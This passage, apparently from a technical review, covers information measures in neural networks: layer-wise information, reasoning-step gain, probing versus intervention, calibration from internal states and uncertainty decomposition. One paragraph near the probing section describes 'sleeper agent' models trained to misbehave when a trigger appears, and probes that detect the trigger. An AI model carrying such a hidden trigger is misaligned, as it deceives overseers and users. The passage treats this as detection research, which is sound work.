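If two equally common tokens have vectors at right angles and each always produces its own state, the true information is 1 bit. The estimate is 0.81 bits if the two states are also at right angles, but it falls to 0.06 bits if they are 10 degrees apart, even though a linear classifier could still separate them perfectly. The estimate might therefore drop at layer 12 only because the last layer brings all states closer together. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern with other similarity scores, but this could affect those scores in the same way.

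Their better evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't need the estimator. They froze the model's weights and learned only one multiplier for each layer's update. Fitting the multipliers to data unlike the training data gave the last layers less weight than fitting them to familiar data. On the number sequences, the multipliers fitted to unfamiliar data raised accuracy on other clocks from 39% to 65% but lowered it on the 13-hour clock from 100% to 72%. This supports the claim that the last layers specialise in the training task, but it doesn't show that they lose information about the answer.

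### Why measured information can rise

The estimate rises from almost nothing to 0.272 in the first half of the curve. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which implies that no layer can add Shannon information about the correct token. The inequality applies to the states at all positions taken together, but Chang and colleagues measured only the last position.

Attention can bring information to that position from elsewhere. Suppose the last element on the 13-hour clock has an S-value of 4. The step can be anything from 1 to 12, so the next value could be any of the other 12. The last element alone carries log₂(13/12), or 0.12, bits of information about the answer. Once attention brings in the element before it, the step is known, and the information at the last position rises to the full 3.70 bits, which the text already contained.

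A layer can also raise the V-information without adding any Shannon information, as the hidden layer did for XOR, and a later layer can lower it again. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's states as summaries of texts for 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer performed better than the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. One likely reason is that the last layers rearrange the state to suit next-token prediction, which makes other properties harder for a simple reader to extract. The results don't establish that the information about those properties has been lost.

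In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) studied layer deletion, a more surprising way to raise the measured information. Their pruning method repeatedly removes the layer whose deletion most improves accuracy on a set of validation questions, until no deletion helps. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. No deletion improved its 87.5% accuracy on a test of similar problems, but deleting five layers raised its accuracy on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from 36.7% to 44.1%.

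Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's states to estimate how much information they held about the answer. The estimate dropped markedly at several layers, and deleting the layers selected by the pruning method consistently raised it at the next layer. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless rejected the explanation that pruning works by removing bottlenecks, because the method also deleted layers that had increased the information.

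They propose instead that unfamiliar questions push the states away from the distances and lengths that later layers can handle, and that some layers amplify the problem. To test this, they kept layer 23 but added a matrix after it that approximately reversed its effect. On high-school mathematics questions, the full model scored 36.0%, the model without layer 23 scored 37.8%, and the model with the reversing matrix scored 37.5%. Reversing the layer's effect therefore produced most of the small gain that came from removing it. This doesn't establish that distances and lengths are responsible, since the matrix also reverses the layer's other effects.

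### The information in each reasoning step

Written reasoning is easier to read than a layer's state, but a fluent step may contribute nothing to the answer. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure the contribution of a step by how much it helps to predict the correct answer Y. If X_j is the text up to step j, then

information gain of step j = E[log p(Y|X_j)] − E[log p(Y|X_(j−1))]

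Estimating the gain requires fine-tuning a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct answer from partly finished reasoning. The gain is the drop in the supervisor's log loss when its input includes one more step. Without averaging, the formula gives the gain for a single step in a single solution, much like PVI. Training requires the correct final answers but no human ratings of the steps.

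The gain that Ton and colleagues describe as mutual information is better described as usable information. In one test, they gave Llama-3-8B two numbers, x and y, and asked for 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y. The question determines the answer, so none of these steps can add Shannon information about it. The steps still help the supervisor because it can't do all the arithmetic at once.

The table compares information gain with an outcome model, which reads the same unfinished reasoning and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. In the second test, GPT-4 wrote solutions to school problems with every multiplication deliberately wrong. The third test used people's ratings of the steps in solutions to competition problems.

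| Test | Step | Quality | Information gain | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3x | 80% correct | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| | 2y | 98% correct | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | 3x + 2y | 42% correct | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| School problems | Addition | Correct | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| | Division | Correct | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| | Subtraction | Correct | 1.06 | 0.013 |
| | Multiplication | Wrong | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Competition problems | Rated good | – | 0.168 | 0.744 |
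| | Rated neutral | – | −0.011 | 0.745 |
| | Rated wrong | – | 0.058 | 0.734 |

Information gain avoided two mistakes that the outcome model made. On the arithmetic, Llama's errors depended mostly on x and y. The outcome model failed there because it could predict an error from the question alone, so the steps didn't change its estimate. On the school problems, it flagged subtraction as well as multiplication, because Ton and colleagues had made the two appear together in every solution with a wrong answer.

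A low gain doesn't always mean an error, though, because a correct step adds little if the supervisor could already work out its result. On the competition problems, the steps that people rated wrong had a higher average gain than those they rated neutral. Mutual information can't be negative, so the neutral steps' negative average must come from an imperfect supervisor or chance.

Judging single steps is harder than finding a weak operation across many problems. On the arithmetic, a threshold on the gain caught 51% of wrong steps and flagged 2% of correct ones. On the school problems, it caught 95% of wrong steps but also flagged 62% of correct ones. On the competition problems, with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, it classified 74% correctly, compared with 69% for the outcome model. The gain could help a person decide which steps to check first, but it is too unreliable to replace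 checking.

### Peaks at "Wait" and "Hmm"

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mutual information between a model's internal state at each token of its written reasoning and the same model's representation of the correct answer. In six models trained to reason, tested on mathematics problems, this value was low at most tokens and jumped at a few. These peaks made up between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, and the models often produced words such as "So", "Hmm" or "Wait" there. Models without the extra training in reasoning had lower averages and weaker peaks.

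The jumps are less striking than they sound, because Qian and colleagues count a value as a peak if it exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. Values from a bell curve would do so 0.35% of the time, or about twice in 500 tokens. The model with the fewest peaks averaged only slightly more, 2.6 in 508 tokens, while the other five had between 5 and 25.

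On the vertical axis, Qian and colleagues plot the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion rather than mutual information. This criterion measures whether cases that are similar in one respect tend to be similar in another. It is zero for independent variables, but it isn't measured in bits. They also plot curves for single problems. A single problem has one correct answer, with an entropy of zero, so these curves must measure some kind of resemblance between two representations.

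They do prove a connection between information and accuracy. If h₁ to h_T are the states at successive tokens, then

error rate ≤ ½ [H(Y) − Σ I(Y; h_t | h_1, …, h_(t−1))]

This holds for someone who makes the best possible use of the states, which the model may not do. The sum also counts only what each state adds to the earlier ones, whereas each peak measures a state alone, so ten peaks that repeat the same fact would add no more to the sum than one.

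Qian and colleagues then prevented the models from producing the words found at the peaks, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell sharply. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens had little effect. But a random token rarely comes up in a mathematics solution, so a comparison with equally common words would be more convincing. The experiment is good evidence that words like "Wait" help these models, perhaps because they start a check of earlier work. It is weaker evidence about the information in the states, because blocking a word changes everything the model writes afterwards.

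In another experiment, the researchers ran the model's state through the same layer twice whenever it produced one of these words. This improved an 8-billion-parameter model's score on AIME24, a mathematics competition, by 20% in relative terms. The competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement may amount to a few extra correct answers.

### More certain or better informed?

Some recent work measures reasoning without using the correct answer. *InfoDensity* (2026), which proposes rewards for concise reasoning, averages the entropy of the next-token predictions within each reasoning step and treats a fall from one step to the next as progress. This takes little computation, but entropy can also fall when a model becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

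*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves the point with a small example. A model gives two answers, one right and one wrong, a probability of 50% each. Its next reasoning step is effectively a coin toss. One result raises the right answer to 90%, and the other lowers it to 10%. The entropy always falls, from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. But the average change in the logarithm of the right answer's probability is

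½ log₂(0.9/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.1/0.5) = −0.74 bits

So the model always becomes more certain and, on average, its log loss gets worse.

The example works because the model is miscalibrated after the step. It is always 90% confident in one of the answers but right only half the time. If the answers it gave 90% probability were right 90% of the time, the average fall in entropy would equal the average information gain, and both would be 0.53 bits. Falling entropy is therefore evidence of progress only to the extent that the model's answer probabilities are calibrated at each stage.

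*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the model's probabilities for each candidate answer as it reasons. These probabilities show which answer is leading, so they reveal when the model switches from one confident answer to another. Judging whether the switch was an improvement still requires knowing the correct answer or having a reason to trust the probabilities.

### Does the model use the information?

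All of these measures estimate what someone could learn from a state or a text. An explanation of a prediction needs to identify what the model itself used. The two can differ in both directions, even in a tiny network whose state consists of two binary digits, a and b:

| Digits | Label | Network's output | Information in b about the label | Effect of flipping b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b are always equal | a | a | 1 bit | None |
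| a and b are independent coin tosses | a XOR b | a XOR b | 0 bits | The output always changes |

In the first case, the network does not use b, even though b contains all the information about the label. In the second, the network depends completely on b, which alone contains no information about the label.

Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in a large model when they inserted other matrices after layer 23. One was a random rotation, which keeps every distance between states and can be undone, so it preserves all the Shannon information. A linear probe trained on the rotated states could do exactly as well as before, because its weights can absorb the rotation. Yet the model's accuracy fell almost to chance, because the later layers couldn't use the information in that form.

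A probe may succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest, such as how common a word is when the question is about grammar. A flexible probe may also learn arbitrary patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy. If a probe is right 97% of the time on real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its flexibility. Minimum description length counts the complexity of the probe as well as its errors, so a property scores well only if a simple probe can extract it. Both checks improve the evidence that information is present and easy to extract, but neither tests whether the model uses it.

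That requires changing the state and observing what the model does. Amnesic probing removes a property from the state. If a linear probe detects the property along a direction w, the researcher replaces the state h with

h′ = h − [(h·w)/(w·w)] w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably used something in that direction. Activation patching transplants information instead. The researcher runs the model on one text that has the property and another that doesn't, and copies the relevant part of the state from the first run into the second. If the output of the second run moves towards that of the first, the copied part was enough to influence it.

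These tests can also mislead. If a network takes a majority vote among three identical copies of the label, flipping any one copy doesn't change the prediction, even though the network uses all three. Removing a direction can also damage other information along it, so the model may fail for an unrelated reason. A transplanted state may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Researchers can partly control for these problems by removing random directions of the same size and by testing several components together.

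Information measures can still help researchers choose where to intervene in such experiments, since testing every part of every layer of a large model would take a great deal of computation. They can also measure the size of an effect. If a patch lowers a patient's predicted probability of illness from 0.95 to 0.60, the KL divergence from the original prediction to the new one is 0.48 bits.

For some purposes, the information only needs to be present. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a particular year, appeared in the prompt. A linear probe of the residual stream distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe had been fitted to generic questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, with no examples of the trigger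 or the harmful behaviour. Such a probe can work as an alarm even if the model never uses the direction that the probe measures, as long as the two kinds of prompt remain easy to separate.

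## Does the way a prediction forms inside a model give better confidence than the final output?

A network computes its final probabilities from its internal states, so by the data processing inequality, those states hold at least as much information about whether the prediction is right. A confidence score that uses all of these states could therefore be better than one based only on the final probabilities. But extracting any extra information requires training another model, and "better" can mean two different things.

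### Ranking errors and matching frequencies

Failure prediction means ranking predictions so that wrong ones receive lower confidence than right ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, six correctly with confidence 0.95 and four incorrectly with confidence 0.85. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.91, while 60% of the answers are right, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. A user could catch every mistake by rejecting answers with confidence below 0.9, but would be misled by reading 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right, because all of those answers are wrong.

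A model can also be well calibrated but barely able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used several methods to train a language model with 30 billion parameters to state its confidence. One method produced a calibration error of only 0.023 on mathematics problems but an AUROC of 0.508, probably because the model stated nearly the same number every time. Recalibration would fix the model in the first example by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, but it can't help the second model, which needs new information about each answer.

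### Pointwise information as a confidence score

Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the information an input carries about a label can serve as confidence in that label. They compared pointwise V-information (PVI) with two other measures for a single case:

PMI = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

PSI = average over random directions θ of log₂ [p(y|θ·x) / p(y)]

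Pointwise mutual information (PMI) uses the true probabilities, which researchers have to estimate. Pointwise V-information (PVI) replaces them with probabilities from two fitted predictors, g′ (which sees the input) and g (which sees a blank). Pointwise sliced mutual information (PSI) projects x, often a layer's activations, onto a random direction, so each estimate involves only one number. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) applies PSI to the hidden states of language models.

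All three need the correct label, and for a new case the natural substitute is the classifier's predicted label ŷ. The score then measures how far the input raises that label's probability above its base rate.

On standard image classifiers and datasets, PVI predicted failures better than PMI, PSI and existing methods that leave the network unchanged. Its calibration matched that of temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a fitted number.

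Any improvement from PVI may not come from the information measure itself. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the fitted predictor g′ gives the predicted class a probability of 0.8. The PVI is log₂(0.8/0.1), or 3 bits. In every case, PVI is the logarithm of the probability from g′ plus log₂ 10. Taking the logarithm and adding a constant don't change the order of the cases, so PVI has the same AUROC as the plain probability g′[x](ŷ). On balanced data, any gain over the original classifier's confidence must therefore come from g′. g′ may help because it gives ŷ a lower probability when it favours a different class from the original classifier. An earlier abstract of *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks* reports that other confidence methods can improve when PVI replaces their softmax probabilities, but a better-fitted predictor could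 also explain this. Testing g′[x](ŷ) on its own as a control would settle whether PVI adds anything.

With unbalanced classes, subtracting the base rate changes the order of the predictions, sometimes for the worse. If 1% of people have a disease, a diagnosis of "ill" at 60% has a PVI of 5.9 bits, while a diagnosis of "healthy" at 99.5% has a PVI of 0.007 bits. The "ill" diagnosis is much more informative, even though it is far more likely to be wrong.

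PSI has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how activations are scaled. If one activation determines the label and another contains strong noise, most random directions mix the two and reveal little about the label. Reversibly shrinking the noisy activation raises the sliced information, although the Shannon information stays the same. PSI therefore doesn't satisfy the data processing inequality, and *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) suggests that this makes it less expressive.

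Other work on images is divided. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that scores based on output probabilities were the best at detecting misclassified images, both for convolutional networks and for a vision transformer. But *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026), which studies a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, divided pairs of images into four groups by the model's confidence. Within each group, that confidence was close to useless for predicting failures, while a probe of the internal features still worked. The grouping exaggerates the contrast because it leaves little variation in confidence within a group. Still, the probe must have used information that the confidence score lacked, and it also outperformed that score without the grouping in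 all but one category of images.

### TriLens: entropies from three parts of every layer

An entropy profile records how spread out a language model's prediction is at each layer, as read through the logit lens. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) extends the profile to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. It applies the lens to the residual stream, the attention update and the feed-forward update at every layer, and computes the entropy of each, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 entropies. A small neural network trained on labelled answers turns these into a score.

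The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks. Each benchmark supplied 10,000 examples, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table averages the AUROC over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The ICR Probe, the strongest earlier method, tracks updates to the residual stream, and SAPLMA classifies the hidden states directly.

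| Score | Trained on labelled answers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | No | 0.630 |
| Average entropy of the final predictions | No | 0.681 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.767 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.788 |
| Residual-stream entropies | Yes | 0.868 |
| Residual-stream and feed-forward entropies | Yes | 0.893 |
| Residual-stream and attention entropies | Yes | 0.897 |
| TriLens (all three) | Yes | 0.909 |

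TriLens beat the ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 12.1 points on average. An ordinary entropy profile, taken from the residual stream alone, accounts for about 8 of those points. The whole profile matters too. When Yang and colleagues used the residual-stream entropy at a single layer as the score, the AUROC averaged only 0.755, even with the best layer chosen for each combination. That layer was sometimes near the start of the model and sometimes the last.

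Several ablations support the use of three entropies. Repeating the residual-stream entropies three times, to match the number of inputs, made no difference to a linear probe. Adding a measure of disagreement between attention and the feed-forward part raised the AUROC by only 0.001 on average. Yang and colleagues also tried the divergence between each layer's prediction and the last layer's, which did about 7 points worse than the entropies on its own and added almost nothing to them. An entropy profile can miss a switch from one confident answer to another, but such switches apparently didn't contribute much here.

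The size of TriLens's lead over the ICR Probe is less certain than the lead itself. In a separate set of controls with the same kind of neural network, TriLens averaged 0.869 instead of 0.909, which would reduce the lead to about 8 points.

A larger concern is that the models didn't write all the answers. Yang and colleagues fed finished answers through each model and recorded its states. For two of the benchmarks, the right and wrong answers came with the data, and for the other two, the paper doesn't explain where they came from. A wrong answer that the model would never have written may disturb its states more than a mistake of its own, to which it presumably assigned a higher probability. The results therefore show that the entropies can distinguish right from wrong among supplied answers, but not how well they would detect the model's own errors.

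A trained probe may also learn shortcuts. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict correctness. Testing a probe on new data partly checks for this. Yang and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other three. TriLens averaged 0.848, compared with 0.738 for the ICR Probe and 0.678 for SAPLMA. This is good evidence against shortcuts specific to one benchmark, though all four benchmarks consist of English questions with short answers.

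### Confidence from earlier layers, language by language

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, looked for better confidence in the intermediate predictions without training a probe. They take the answer that the model finally chooses, ŷ, and define the confidence at layer ℓ as the probability that the logit lens gives to this answer:

confidence at layer ℓ = p_ℓ(ŷ)

On exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in the other languages. Its English calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, calibration peaked in the last quarter of the layers and then got worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training mostly on English adapts the last layers to English and makes them work less well for other languages.

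The LACE method averages the predictions of the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer. It selects these layers separately for each language, using validation questions. The table gives results on separate test questions for LLaMA3 and for Aya, a model built for many languages.

| Confidence | LLaMA3: calibration error | LLaMA3: AUROC | Aya: calibration error | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
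| Last layer | 22.4% | 0.641 | 24.4% | 0.683 |
| Last layer, isotonic regression | 20.2% | 0.635 | 9.2% | 0.681 |
| LACE | 6.0% | 0.729 | 11.4% | 0.684 |
| LACE, temperature scaling | 4.3% | 0.734 | 4.9% | 0.685 |
| LACE, isotonic regression | 3.1% | 0.691 | 3.5% | 0.671 |

The comparison of calibration errors gives LACE an advantage, because LACE gets a separate recalibration function for each language while the last layer gets one for all of them. The AUROC is more revealing because Zhou and colleagues compute it within each language and then average, so recalibrating the last layer for each language couldn't raise it. LLaMA3's increase of 9 points must therefore come from the earlier layers. A version of LLaMA with 70 billion parameters gained even more, from 0.652 to 0.794. Aya's AUROC barely changed, so recalibrating its last layer separately for each language might have worked as well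 as LACE.

A low calibration error at an intermediate layer can also arise when the layer's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Early layers give the eventual answer almost no probability, and the last layer of an overconfident model gives it too much, so the average confidence has to pass close to the accuracy somewhere in between. LLaMA3 solved 18% of a set of school mathematics problems in Bengali, and one measure of its confidence had a calibration error of 66% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. Zhou and colleagues chose layer 23 after seeing the results for all the layers.

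Choosing layers on one part of the data and testing them on another produced smaller gains. For languages other than English, LACE reduced calibration error from 38.4% to 19.3% on the mathematics problems and from 25.7% to 21.1% on open-ended questions. In English, it increased calibration error by about 3 percentage points on both.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

Most users see only the confidence that a chatbot states in words, not its layers or probabilities. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared this stated confidence with what a linear probe could predict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. They had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers.

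In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80 after grouping into bins. On new questions, a probe of this kind explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and a second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, and −1 means opposite). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

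The geometry is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Probes at right angles can also give similar readings. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have a cosine of 0 but agree on every question. Miao and Ungar recognise part of the problem and also compare sets of ten directions, which are about as far apart as random sets, but this still compares angles, not readings. The poor calibration of the stated numbers, together with a probe that predicts accuracy fairly well, is stronger evidence for a gap.

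They report a further effect when a single prompt requests both a confidence and a solution. They compared the direction from low to high confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 when the prompt requested only a confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it requested both. They attribute this to reasoning contaminating the confidence estimate. But their prompt requests the confidence before the solution, and they took the states from the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any reasoning. The wording of the request is therefore a more likely cause.

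Their remedy has two stages. First, isotonic regression on held-out questions converts the probe's output into a target confidence. Second, they add a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's internal state, choosing the multiple that makes the stated confidence match the target on average. On competition mathematics, steering could move Mistral's average stated confidence from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. Steering toward the probe's targets reduced the expected calibration error from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

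All the new information in the steered confidence comes from the probe. Steering only makes the model output the probe's estimate, less precisely, since Miao and Ungar average 50 statements per question. An application that can read the model's states could display the recalibrated probe's estimate directly.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Developers can also train the model to state better numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a high reward. If the model states a confidence p at the end of its reasoning, the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. For an answer with a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

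q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest at p = q, so honest confidence pays best. The highest value is q², so accuracy pays as well. On factual questions, training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating 35.8% would have scored 0.230, so the model learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones and didn't just lower its confidence across the board. Through the logit lens, Guo and colleagues saw the original model settle on a high number in its last layers for right and wrong answers alike. After training, the last layers shifted many wrong answers to low numbers.

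A second experiment trained the model to write a marker whenever it was unsure during its reasoning. The rewards were 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. These values make the marker, a yes-or-no warning, worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. Combined with a probe that determined when to look up more information, the marker flagged 88% of wrong answers, up from 15% before training.

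The right confidence also depends on whether the model produces it before or after reasoning. Before reasoning, the confidence can only reflect how often the model solves similar questions, while afterwards it can reflect the particular answer. Finlay and colleagues train a model to output both. The model attempts each problem several times. The target for the first confidence is the share of attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if the attempt it follows was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward for each confidence falls with its squared distance from the target.

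Finlay and colleagues argue that each confidence needs its own target. This is clearly true for the second confidence, because the share of successful attempts at a problem is the same whether a particular answer is right or wrong. The argument is weaker for the first. Even when the target is the result of a single attempt, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true success rate, as with the reward that Guo and colleagues used. Averaging over attempts makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't change which confidence gives the highest average reward.

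To test the matching, they trained another version with the two targets swapped. The table gives the expected calibration error of the confidence after reasoning. The models had been trained only on mathematics.

| Questions | 7B model: matched | 7B model: swapped | 30B model: matched | 30B model: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
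| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matched targets gave better calibration than swapped ones on every unfamiliar set of questions. The swapped version also states two numbers, so this doesn't show that stating two is necessary. In the smaller model, the best method with a single confidence had an error of 0.059 on mathematics, about twice that of CALIBER. In the larger model, CALIBER's error was 0.022, close to the 0.027 of a method that asks only for a confidence after the answer. That method had a slightly higher AUROC. Confidence also changed only modestly during reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by an average of 3.6 when it was wrong.

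On SimpleQA, the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and even the trained confidence was off by 30 to 40 percentage points. The calibration learned on mathematics evidently didn't carry over to questions about obscure facts.

### Turning an internal score into a probability

A PVI of 3 bits is not a probability of being right, and a probe's output is such a probability only for data similar to the data it was fitted on. Developers have to recalibrate either score on held-out cases before reading it as a probability.

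The held-out cases must contain errors at the rate that users will meet. Suppose a hallucination probe is calibrated on data in which half the answers are wrong, and it gives an answer an 80% chance of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of the model's answers are wrong in use, and the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed as before, the odds fall to 4 × 1/9, or 0.44 to 1, which is a 31% chance of error. The AUROC is the same in both settings, so it does not reveal the problem. Yang and colleagues balanced their data this way and reported only the AUROC, so anyone who wants probabilities from TriLens would have to recalibrate it on the model's own answers.

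The choice of recalibration function also matters. For LLaMA3, adding isotonic regression to LACE gave the lowest calibration error but cut the AUROC from 0.729 to 0.691, probably because it gave many different scores the same value. The Brier score didn't improve. Temperature scaling left a slightly higher calibration error but gave a better Brier score and a better ranking, so it would be the better choice for most uses.

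Even a well-recalibrated score can fail on the errors that matter most. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses temperature scaling on held-out data to recalibrate a probe that reads the states behind each step of a model's reasoning. The probe overlooked failures more often when a problem was beyond the model's ability than when the model came close to the right answer. Wrong answers were a minority of the calibration data, so the overall calibration could look good despite these oversights. Developers can find such gaps only by checking the score separately for each kind of failure, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

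## How much of a model's uncertainty is noise and how much is ignorance?

Even a perfectly calibrated model may predict a 50% chance of illness for either of two reasons. Half of all patients with the same records may fall ill, with nothing in the records to show which half. Or the model may have seen too few similar patients to estimate their rate of illness. More training data would not remove the first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, but could remove the second, called epistemic. A hospital would add a new blood test to reduce the first and collect more records to reduce the second.

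What counts as noise depends on the available features, since a new test can make a random-looking outcome predictable. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore describe the split between noise and ignorance as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

### Splitting the entropy

Training data rarely settle a model's parameters completely. Suppose that several settings θ remain plausible, and that each gives its own probabilities for the case at hand. The overall prediction is their average, and its entropy splits by the definition of mutual information:

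H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain, on average, if we knew the correct parameters. Researchers use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is how much knowing the parameters would reduce our uncertainty about the outcome, on average, and researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Averaging over every plausible setting is impossible for a neural network, so researchers use an ensemble of M models. The most popular kind, a deep ensemble, consists of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points, usually five to ten of them. If member m outputs the distribution p_m, and p̄ is the average of these distributions, then

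total = H(p̄)

aleatoric = (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

epistemic = total − aleatoric = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m‖p̄)

The last line shows that the epistemic part is the members' average divergence from their own mean. Here are three ensembles of two members each, with all uncertainties in bits:

| Members' probabilities of illness | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
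| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two ensembles make the same overall prediction, 0.5, but only the second has any measured ignorance. The third has none either, which would be wrong if the true rate were 50% and both members had made the same mistake.

### Wimmer's axioms

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed six properties that measures of noise and ignorance should have and argued that the entropy split lacks several of them. With two labels, the model's state of knowledge is a belief about a single number, the true probability of illness.

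| Axiom | Requirement | Does the entropy split meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No part is negative | Yes |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the model is sure of the probability | Yes |
| A2 | Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest when every probability is equally plausible | Only the total |
| A3 | Spreading a belief out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Only the epistemic part; the total stays the same |
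| A4 | Moving a belief towards 50%, without changing its shape, raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Always for the total, not always for the aleatoric part |
| A5 | Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

The failure of A2 is the most striking. A uniform belief, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the average entropy over these probabilities is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, about the same as for a belief split evenly between 0.8 and 0.2. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the belief is split evenly between 0 and 1, where the outcome is certain under either probability and the only uncertainty is which of the two is correct.

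The table lists mutual information as satisfying A3, but Wimmer and colleagues claim that it doesn't. Their example compares an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 with the uniform belief. A3 doesn't apply there because the averages differ (0.70 and 0.50), and the mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. In general, spreading a belief around the same average leaves the entropy of the average unchanged and lowers the average entropy, because entropy is a concave function. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it can only grow. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with several of the same authors, lists A3 among the properties of a measure that, with two labels, is twice the mutual information.

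A2 and the strict form of A3 also contradict each other. Replacing each probability θ in the uniform belief with a gamble that gives 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise produces an even split between 0 and 1. Each gamble averages θ, so this is a spread of the kind in A3. A3 then requires the split to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, while A2 requires it to have no more. No measure can satisfy both unless A3 is weakened to allow a tie.

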